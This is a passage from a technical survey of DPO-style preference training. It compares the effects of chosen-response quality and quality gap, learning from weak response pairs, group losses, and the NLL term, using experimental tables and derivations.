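$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_c}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

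The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen responses, and the second weakly pulls the policy towards the reference model. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Lowering the probability of the rejected responses therefore has almost no net effect as long as all pairs have a gradient weight near one half.

The proof replaces the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ with $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{4}$, which is accurate only while the implicit rewards are close together. When the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, the true gradient weight is 0.119 and the approximate one is 0. The prediction was still fairly accurate in practice. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of online DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen responses.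 On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. The starting model had scored 12.7%.

### Varying quality and gap separately

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt from several models and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on different combinations, averaging three runs each. These are the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts:

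| Chosen | Rejected | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% |

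Raising the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Pairing a best chosen response with a high-quality rejected one also beat pairing a high-quality chosen response with the worst rejected one, although the quality gap within the pair was less than half as wide. The win rate still rose each time the rejected response got worse, but there was no such steady trend on Open Assistant 2.

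The lower half of the table cannot separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap, because a better chosen response also widens the gap when the rejected one stays the same. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback. Four combined higher- or lower-quality chosen responses with a larger or smaller gap. The other two reused chosen responses from the first four with different rejected ones, so that only the gap changed.

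| Mean score, chosen | Mean gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Better chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected responses was about 3.5, and 7.1 points when it was about 1.4. Widening the gap with identical chosen responses added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from widening the gap at constant quality, but the chosen responses improved in those comparisons too (from −6.59 to −5.15, for example), so 1.4 and 0.8 are better estimates of the gap's effect.

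This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen response mattered more over the range tested. But a reward model trained on preferences had picked the chosen responses, and most of the effect is on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changing the chosen response from low to best while keeping the worst as the rejected response raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.4%.

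The effect was smaller in a related experiment. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the study by Pan and colleagues, replaced UltraFeedback's chosen responses with the highest-scoring samples from the starting model. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs, and a second round raised this to 58.6%. The replacement also made the chosen responses on-policy, so quality may not be the only cause.

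Kim and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect better samples to speed up learning. In a simplified model whose responses are single numbers, they replace one response in each pair with the best of $K$ samples. This raises the curvature of the loss and an upper bound on its gradient when the policy is far from the target, but lowers the curvature when the policy is near it.

### Learning from two weak responses

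Geng and colleagues measure response quality with a utility $\mu(x,y)$, which can be human preference or anything else one wants to improve. They hypothesise that preference training on some natural pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, can improve the model beyond $\mu(x,y_c)$ even though the chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce. SFT on that response would therefore hurt the model or at best do nothing.

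Their simplest test used the number of bold section headings in a response as the utility. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, asked to include bold sections, wrote 5.9 on average. Geng and colleagues then trained it on responses with fixed numbers of sections:

| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
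| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections lowered the number of sections, as expected. Training it to prefer three sections to two raised the number to 81.1, although no response in that training data had more than three. Two control runs, one with the preference reversed and one with equal numbers of sections in both responses, show that the direction of the difference caused the rise. However, the trained model made nearly every word a heading, and nothing in the pairs indicated how many headings would be too many.

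To test general quality, Geng and colleagues built UltraFeedback-Weak by removing from UltraFeedback every response from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. The strongest remaining generator, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1091, below both models they trained, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (1103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1176). SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3B model's average went from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and to 59.0 with DPO.

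In another experiment, the chosen responses could not exceed the model's ability, because the model wrote them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers over those of a smaller 3B model in the same family. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the preference reversed instead lowered the score to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain from DPO is small, and much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from a larger experiment.

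### Two small models in place of the Tülu 3 recipe

The developers of Tülu 3 built its preference data with strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score the responses. Geng and colleagues used the same starting model and prompts, but built their data with models of at most 3 billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, they treated the larger model's response as better, so Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct generated all the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct generated all the rejected ones. Generating this data took about 6% of the computation used to generate the original data.

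| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 41.6 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT only | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| + DPO, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| + DPO, Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |
| + DPO, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 |

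The cheap pairs matched the expensive ones. They also did so with a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, averaging 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original OLMo 2 pairs.

The chosen responses were stronger on some tasks than the averages suggest. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote them, solved twice as many of the competition problems in MATH as the starting model, so the gain there could come from learning better mathematics from the chosen responses. The results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, are better evidence of learning from the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 64.0 on IFEval, but training on its responses raised the starting model's score from 71.3 to 78.6. Training on chosen responses from the 1.5B model also raised the starting model's GSM8K score by 3.8 points, even though the 1.5B model scored almost 10 points below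 the starting model on that test.

Labelling the pairs by model size worked fairly well. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and relabelling all the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from labelling by size. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured longer responses, which the benchmark's length correction then penalised.

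### What the formula allows

These results seem to contradict the ceiling that Pan and colleagues describe, but their own formula allows a policy to do better than the chosen responses. Take an invented prompt with three types of response. Each row gives the share of each type:

| Distribution | Worst type | Middle type | Best type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chosen | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
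| Rejected | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The ratios of chosen to rejected are 0.71, 1.5 and 2. At $\beta = 0.5$ the formula squares each ratio and multiplies it by the reference probability, which gives 0.306, 0.675 and 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by the total of 1.381 gives the best type a probability of 0.29. At $\beta = 1$ its probability is just below its share of the chosen responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used, its probability is more than four times that share, even though half of the chosen responses are of the worst type.

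Their example of a policy that exactly matches the chosen distribution therefore requires $\beta = 1$. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best type's share is above 0.99.

Their second theorem does imply something like a ceiling, because there the rejected responses change along with the policy. Setting $\pi_r$ equal to the policy itself and solving the formula gives

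$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_c(y \mid x)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

This is a compromise between the chosen distribution and the reference model, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the best type's share is only 0.19. A policy that went further would write more responses of the best type than the chosen set contains. This arrangement sets a ceiling there because it always rejects the policy's own response without comparing it with the chosen one, even when the policy's response is better.

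A low $\beta$ may also help explain why Geng and colleagues saw so much improvement from weak pairs, because the formula extrapolates further when $\beta$ is low. They divided each response's log-probabilities by its length and, for UltraFeedback-Weak, tried $\beta$ values of 5 and 10. For two responses of 500 tokens, these are equivalent to ordinary $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.02.

### Going beyond the responses in the data

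In the three-type example, the best type already appears among the chosen responses, and the optimum only makes it more common. The example doesn't cover the test with bold headings, where the model went from three sections to 81, because the formula gives no ratio for responses that appear in neither distribution.

Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss does not determine how much probability a policy gives to responses outside the data, or how it divides that probability among them. The effect of training on these responses depends on how the network generalises. For responses inside the data, they show that a gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current policy predicts. That prediction starts at 50%, so a mediocre response that usually beats its rivals will gain probability, however good the model's other responses are.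 This analysis treats responses separately, but in a real network, Kim and colleagues observed that a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

To study generalisation mathematically, Geng and colleagues turned to logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each model is a vector that sorts inputs into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true vector $\theta^*$. A student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a less accurate one, $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

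$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the three models' angles to $\theta^*$. The part of the update that points towards $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however poor both are. The rest of the update consists of the teachers' errors. It does harm if it reinforces the student's own errors, and the student improves if

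$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, E$$

where $E$ measures how far the update's errors line up with the student's. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so $E$ is usually small. For a student that is 80% accurate, with teachers at 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs would help in more than 2,000 dimensions.

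The theorem shows that improvement is possible, but the gain can be tiny. If the errors in this example are exactly at right angles, the student reaches 80.2% at the best stopping point. With further training, its accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of either teacher. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the language-model results but does not explain their size.

### The smallest useful gap and the weakest useful response

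Geng and colleagues also measured how much better the chosen response needs to be than the rejected one. They paired the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with one another to make 21 datasets, and used GPT-4o to score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 pairs fitted the same pattern.

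This agrees with the other experiments more than the opposing conclusions suggest. Xiao and colleagues also found that the rejected response's exact score mattered little unless it was close to the chosen response's score or the lowest in the pool. Pan and colleagues gained little from widening gaps that were already clear. The two responses in a pair seem to need a noticeable gap in quality, but making it larger seems to add little.

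Chosen responses also need a minimum quality. For each generator of chosen responses, Geng and colleagues used the rejected responses that gave the best result. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the starting model, gave smaller gains than the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Once the generator was about as good as the starting model, at 3B, better chosen responses made little further difference. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the generator was stronger than the starting model, and its gains grew with the generator's strength. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model.

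Limited coverage could explain this minimum. A much weaker generator rarely writes anything as good as the trained model's usual answers, so the pairs compare poor responses with worse ones. The loss then does not determine how likely the trained model is to produce better responses.

So the quality of the chosen responses matters, but it isn't a strict ceiling. The studies disagree about whether raising it still helps once the chosen responses are as good as the model's own. Pan and colleagues saw steady gains up to their best responses, while Geng and colleagues saw a plateau. The different measures probably explain some of this disagreement, since Pan and colleagues' gains were largest on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues averaged. Pan and colleagues' best responses were also the highest-scoring of five for each prompt, which differs from taking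 every response from one stronger model. Nobody has varied both kinds of quality in a single experiment.

Responses can also be too good for the model being trained. Training on pairs in which the 72B model's response was preferred to the 32B or 14B model's made the starting model worse, and the probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall is especially harmful when even the rejected response is much better than what the model writes, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

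### Gaps in mathematical reasoning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on long mathematical solutions, starting from Nemotron-8B. One dataset contained solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, with a verified correct solution chosen over an incorrect one. The other paired solutions from s1-7B with solutions from the weaker s1-3B, without checking any answers. DPO on each dataset improved the model by a similar amount, although SFT on the s1-7B solutions made it worse.

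Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, while scores in science and programming rose steadily. They credit the wider gap. But with the rejected solutions fixed, the chosen solutions improved as the gap widened, so either change could explain the gains, as in the first experiment by Pan and colleagues.

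Correct final answers mattered surprisingly little in an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They used Nemotron-4B's solutions to the same 3,500 problems to build four datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect solutions as the chosen and rejected responses. All four improved on the starting model's mathematics average of about 71.1%, even the one that chose incorrect solutions over correct ones. Choosing correct over incorrect solutions gave the best result, 73.0%, and pairing two incorrect solutions gave the worst, 71.9%.

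Lee and colleagues infer that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. They may be right, but an improvement from reversed labels could also mean that some of the gain does not depend on which solution is better. By contrast, performance fell when Geng and colleagues reversed their labels. The differences in Lee and colleagues' results are small enough that a run with randomly assigned labels would be a useful check.

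Better evidence for the role of reasoning comes from selecting individual pairs. A judge model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- faithful use of the facts in the problem
- a sensible overall strategy
- steps that follow from one another
- accurate calculation
- relevance, without digressions or repetition

When s1-32B wrote the chosen responses and s1-3B the rejected ones, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in any one quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. On the harder mathematics problems, the full set reached 60% accuracy and the selected sets came within 0.65 points of it. Selecting by how well the steps followed from one another gave the most consistent results. The gap between two generators is only an average across pairs, and these results suggest that many individual pairs add little.

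### Gaps that point the wrong way

A generator that is better overall can still be worse in some respect. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that, in one case, training on pairs from two sizes of one search model lowered a stronger model's score, and attributes this to differences in how the two sizes had been trained.

Safety is a clearer example. Training on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's lowered the Tülu model's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with scores of 57.6 and 71.1, so on this measure the pairs favoured the worse model. This cannot fully explain the drop, because training on pairs that preferred Llama 3B to Llama 1B also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B is the harder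 of the two to jailbreak. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1. All these datasets used the same prompts, which Geng and colleagues suspect are part of the cause.

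## Training on all the responses at once

Even the margin rule, which can take dozens of pairs from one candidate pool, treats each pair as a separate training example. A group objective instead computes a single loss from several chosen and several rejected responses to the same prompt. It uses responses that a stricter selection rule would discard, and how much it raises or lowers the probability of each response depends on the others in the group. The labels limit which losses are possible, since some labellers rank the whole pool and others only separate better responses from worse ones.

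### Ranked responses

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of draws, in which the first response comes from the whole group, the second from those that remain, and so on. In each draw, a response's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its reward. If $u_i$ is the implicit reward of response $i$, the ranking $1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ n$ has probability

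$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{u_j}}$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of $p$. With two responses this is the ordinary DPO loss, and the loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived for complete rankings has the same form. The normalising term $Z(x)$ still cancels, because it would multiply the top and bottom of every fraction by the same factor.

Suppose four responses have implicit rewards of 0.4, 0.1, 0.0 and −0.2, and the labeller ranked them in that order. The ranking has probability 0.338 × 0.378 × 0.550, or 0.070, and the loss is 2.66. At the start of training, all 24 orders are equally likely and the loss is 3.18.

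In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models with a method called PRO, which contrasts the best response with all the others, then the second best with those below it, and so on down the ranking.

A full ranking holds more information than a pair, but the extra information doesn't always help. *LiPO* (2024) reports that the Plackett-Luce loss did no better than DPO on pairs, and suggests that this is because the loss enforces the whole order without using the label values. Its best results came from a loss that also uses those values. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the values more directly, by turning the rewards into a target probability for each response in the group.

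Many labellers can't reliably rank all the responses. An answer checker, for example, sorts eight solutions into correct and incorrect but doesn't rank the solutions within each set.

### Two unranked sets

Let $C$ be the set of chosen responses to a prompt and $R$ the set of rejected ones. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, compared four losses on such sets. All-Pairs averages the DPO loss over every combination of a chosen and a rejected response:

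$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{All-Pairs}} = \frac{1}{|C||R|} \sum_{i \in C} \sum_{j \in R} -\log \sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

Margin compares only the mean implicit rewards of the two sets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Margin}} = -\log \sigma(\bar u_C - \bar u_R)$$

MPO (multi-preference optimisation) is based on the probability that a single Plackett-Luce draw from the whole group gives a chosen response, whichever one it is:

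$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in C} e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k \in C \cup R} e^{u_k}}$$

Softmax sets each chosen response against all the rejected ones together, then averages over the chosen responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Softmax}} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} -\log \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + \sum_{j \in R} e^{u_j}}$$

With one response in each set, all four are the DPO loss.

Suppose the labeller in the earlier example chose the responses at 0.4 and 0.1 and rejected those at 0.0 and −0.2. The table gives each loss and how strongly it pushes each response, measured by the size of the loss's derivative with respect to that response's implicit reward. The losses push chosen responses up and rejected ones down.

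| | All-Pairs | Margin | MPO | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.537 | 0.533 | 0.531 | 0.885 |
| Push on chosen, 0.4 | 0.189 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.275 |
| Push on chosen, 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.175 | 0.311 |
| Push on rejected, 0.0 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.226 | 0.322 |
| Push on rejected, −0.2 | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.185 | 0.264 |

All-Pairs pushes hardest on the lagging chosen response and on the rejected response that is still too high. Softmax also pushes the lagging chosen response harder than the leading one, but it pushes hardest on the higher rejected response. Margin pushes all four responses equally. MPO pushes the leading chosen response harder than the lagging one, so the gap between them tends to widen.

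The Softmax loss compares each chosen response with two rejected ones at once, so it starts at $\log 3$, or 1.10, while the other losses start at 0.693. Its higher value therefore doesn't mean that the policy is doing worse by that measure. With eight rejected responses, the Softmax loss starts at 2.20.

The losses also differ in whether raising the reward of one chosen response is enough to bring them close to zero. If the implicit reward of the leading chosen response rose from 0.4 to 5 and nothing else changed, MPO would fall to 0.012 and Margin to 0.068. All-Pairs would still be 0.303 and Softmax 0.493, because the other chosen response would still be barely ahead of the rejected ones.

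### Groups compared with pairs

Leng and colleagues collected responses from 16 models, with between 0.6 billion and 120 billion parameters, and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, the eight highest-scoring responses became the chosen set and the eight lowest-scoring ones the rejected set. They then discarded the scores. The largest of the three models they trained used four responses in each set to save computation. These are the averages over 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following (13 for Gemma, which was too weak for two of them):

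| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Imitating the chosen responses | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, one random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |
| All-Pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |

*GroupDPO* mainly compares its results with those from random pairs, which take one response from each set. All-Pairs scored 3.5 points higher than random pairs on the 7B model and 3.1 points higher on the 32B model. None of the group losses improved Gemma's results on average.

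Pairing the best response with the worst is a fairer baseline, since most dataset builders would do this. Against this baseline, the advantage of All-Pairs falls to 1.5 and 1.2 points. Leng and colleagues say their conclusion is unchanged, but on the 32B model Softmax only ties with the baseline and Margin does worse.

The 32B results suggest that the remaining advantage of All-Pairs over best against worst, which uses only the most extreme pair, comes from tasks other than mathematics. In mathematics, the two methods averaged almost the same, at 59.6 for All-Pairs and 59.4 for best against worst. On the other tasks, best against worst averaged 57.7, below both random pairs (59.0) and All-Pairs (59.5).

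All these runs had the same number of training steps, so a group run, with 16 responses per prompt instead of two, processed eight times as much text as a run on pairs. Training on pairs with the same amount of computation, perhaps with eight different pairs per prompt, would show how much of the gain comes from treating the responses as a group.

Most of the benefit came from fairly small groups. On the 7B model, All-Pairs averaged 50.6 with four responses per prompt, 51.7 with eight and 52.0 with 16. Softmax peaked at eight. Margin reached only 45.4 with four responses, below ordinary DPO, but the cause may be the choice of $\beta$ rather than the group size. The runs with smaller groups reused the $\beta$ that had worked best for groups of 16, which for Margin was 15, and random-pair DPO also did badly at that value (43.3, against 48.5 at $\beta = 2$).

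### Why averaging over pairs reduces noise

Leng and colleagues attribute the advantage of All-Pairs over random pairs to lower variance. In the group of four, a random pair includes the chosen response at 0.4 half the time. When it does, it pushes that response with a strength of 0.354 or 0.401, depending on the rejected response. Otherwise, the response gets no push. The average push is 0.189, the same as All-Pairs gives every time.

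The same holds for the whole gradient. If $g_{\text{pair}}$ is the gradient from a random pair and $g_{\text{AP}}$ the All-Pairs gradient, then $g_{\text{AP}}$ is the average of $g_{\text{pair}}$ over all the pairs in the group. Both have the same overall mean $\mu$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}} - \mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{AP}} - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}} - g_{\text{AP}}\|^2$$

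The last term is the noise from picking one pair at random. All-Pairs removes this noise, but the noise from sampling the prompts and responses remains. In the 7B runs, All-Pairs had smaller and steadier gradients than random-pair DPO.

This argument can't explain an advantage over pairing the best response with the worst. That method involves no random choice once the pool is fixed, and its average gradient is different. The argument also implies that the gradient from random pairs points in the right direction on average, so training on them for longer should recover some of the difference.

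### Fitting a group into memory

With $G$ responses split evenly, All-Pairs compares $G^2/4$ pairs, which is four pairs for a group of four and 64 for a group of 16. Processing those 64 pairs separately would mean running the language model on 128 responses, although only 16 are distinct.

Running the model once on all 16 responses avoids the repetition but needs too much memory. To compute a gradient, the training program has to keep the network's intermediate results for each response. Each response's gradient depends on the implicit rewards of the others, so the obvious implementation keeps all the intermediate results until it has computed the complete loss. In the main experiments, they exceeded the processors' 80 gigabytes of memory.

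Leng and colleagues solve the problem with two passes. The first computes every implicit reward without storing anything for the gradient. From these numbers the program works out each response's coefficient

$$c_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i}$$

which is the push in the earlier table, with a minus sign for chosen responses. The second pass treats the coefficients as constants and computes the gradient of $\sum_i c_i u_i$, one response at a time. By the chain rule, this equals the gradient of the original loss at the current parameters. The coefficients have to be recalculated at every step.

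This method needs an extra forward pass over each response, but peak memory hardly grows with the size of the group, and the number of model runs grows in proportion to $G$ instead of $G^2$. In a test on a small model, the gradients from the two methods pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.98. The remaining differences came from rounding and the order of calculation.

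### Why chosen responses can become less likely

The group losses, like the DPO loss, can fall while the chosen responses become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this happening under DPO in Pythia-410M, a small language model.

A single gradient step shows how this is possible. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO moves the parameters by a small multiple $\epsilon$ of $g_c - g_r$, which changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

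$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) = \epsilon\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) = \epsilon\big(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

The difference between the two log-probabilities grows by $\epsilon\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ is larger than $\|g_c\|^2$. This can happen only if $g_r$ is longer than $g_c$ and the angle between them is less than 90°. If $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle is 0.6, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by $-0.2\epsilon$ and that of the rejected one by $-2.8\epsilon$.

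Similar responses are therefore likely to cause trouble, since much of what lowers the probability of one also lowers that of the other. This fits a finding by Noam Razin and colleagues, summarised in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), that the most damaging pairs are those whose responses have similar internal representations. Razin and colleagues proposed a score for finding such pairs before training.

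Lowering the probability of the rejected response also has a side effect, which Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland call squeezing. Suppose that at some position in a rejected response, the model gives one token a probability of 80%, another 15% and the token that appears there 5%. A gradient step of size 1 on the model's raw scores, taken only to make the third token less likely, changes the probabilities to 90%, 9% and 1%. The most likely token gains probability, while the second loses over a third of its own, although nothing in the data was evidence against it. The network uses the same parameters in similar contexts, so this shift can spread to the chosen response and lower the probability of any of its tokens that were not already the most likely.

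Another argument concerns the average chosen response. If the reference model was first trained to imitate the chosen responses and reproduces their distribution exactly, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_c \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

Any change to the policy then makes the chosen responses less likely on average. But when the chosen responses come from a different model, or are the best of several samples, their distribution differs from the reference model's and their average probability can rise. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) says earlier work used this kind of argument to conclude that a fall is inevitable, which is too strong for most of the datasets described so far.

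Once a chosen response starts to lose probability, it tends to keep losing it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data lost more in each of the next three. A modified loss, which pulls a response back towards the reference model more strongly the further its probability falls, reduced this to 4.21%.

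### The NLL term

A common remedy is to add an NLL term, which is the SFT loss on the chosen responses. For one pair, with the token counts $|y_c|$ and a weight $\alpha$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

In the group version, Leng and colleagues apply the term to the chosen responses. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and also divide the log-probabilities in the contrastive part by length.

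In the earlier example with a single pair, two states had the same DPO loss of 0.127, although the chosen response had a log-probability of −115 in one and −130 in the other. If that response is 100 tokens long, the NLL term adds 1.15 to the loss in the first state and 1.30 in the second, so the total loss is lower when the chosen response is more likely. The NLL term also continues to raise the probability of the chosen response after the pair is well separated, when the gradient of the contrastive part is almost zero.

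Leng and colleagues trained the 7B model with and without the term. The averages below are from the end of training without the term and from the best reported setting with it.

| Loss | Without NLL | With NLL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one random pair | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Margin | 2.1 | 51.2 |
| MPO | 4.5 | 51.7 |
| Softmax | 8.8 | 50.9 |
| All-Pairs | 11.3 | 52.0 |

Without the NLL term, the group runs improved for the first few hundred steps and then collapsed. Margin reached 42.2 by step 200 but scored zero on almost every benchmark by step 1,139. The implicit reward of the chosen responses dropped sharply in all four runs, and adding the NLL term largely prevented this.

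It is less clear why training on groups collapsed and training on random pairs did not. At the same $\beta$, the group losses pushed the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses further apart, which may have moved the model too far from its starting point. The runs without NLL all used $\beta = 2$, the lowest of the four values tried, and a higher value might have been more stable. When the 4B Qwen 3 base model sampled and labelled new mathematics solutions during training, omitting the NLL term lowered scores by only 0.7 to 3.2 points across the group losses.

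The NLL term could be harmful when the chosen responses are weak. Geng and colleagues improved models by training them to prefer a weak response to a weaker one, but SFT on the same chosen responses made the models worse, and an NLL term would add that same SFT loss. The chosen responses in *GroupDPO* were the best from a pool that included responses from much larger models, so imitating them helped on its own, as the second row of the main results shows.

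### Between two sets and a full ranking

Labels often carry more information than "chosen" and "rejected" without giving a complete ranking. Three proposals from 2026 add different kinds of structure to the group of responses.

*DGPO* (2026) keeps two sets, with solutions to the problem in the prompt as chosen and solutions to its reverse as rejected. A model wrote a reverse problem for each of 817 mathematics problems, giving the answer and asking for one of the original quantities. An extra part of the network estimates how well each solution matches the direction of the question and adjusts that solution's influence on the loss.

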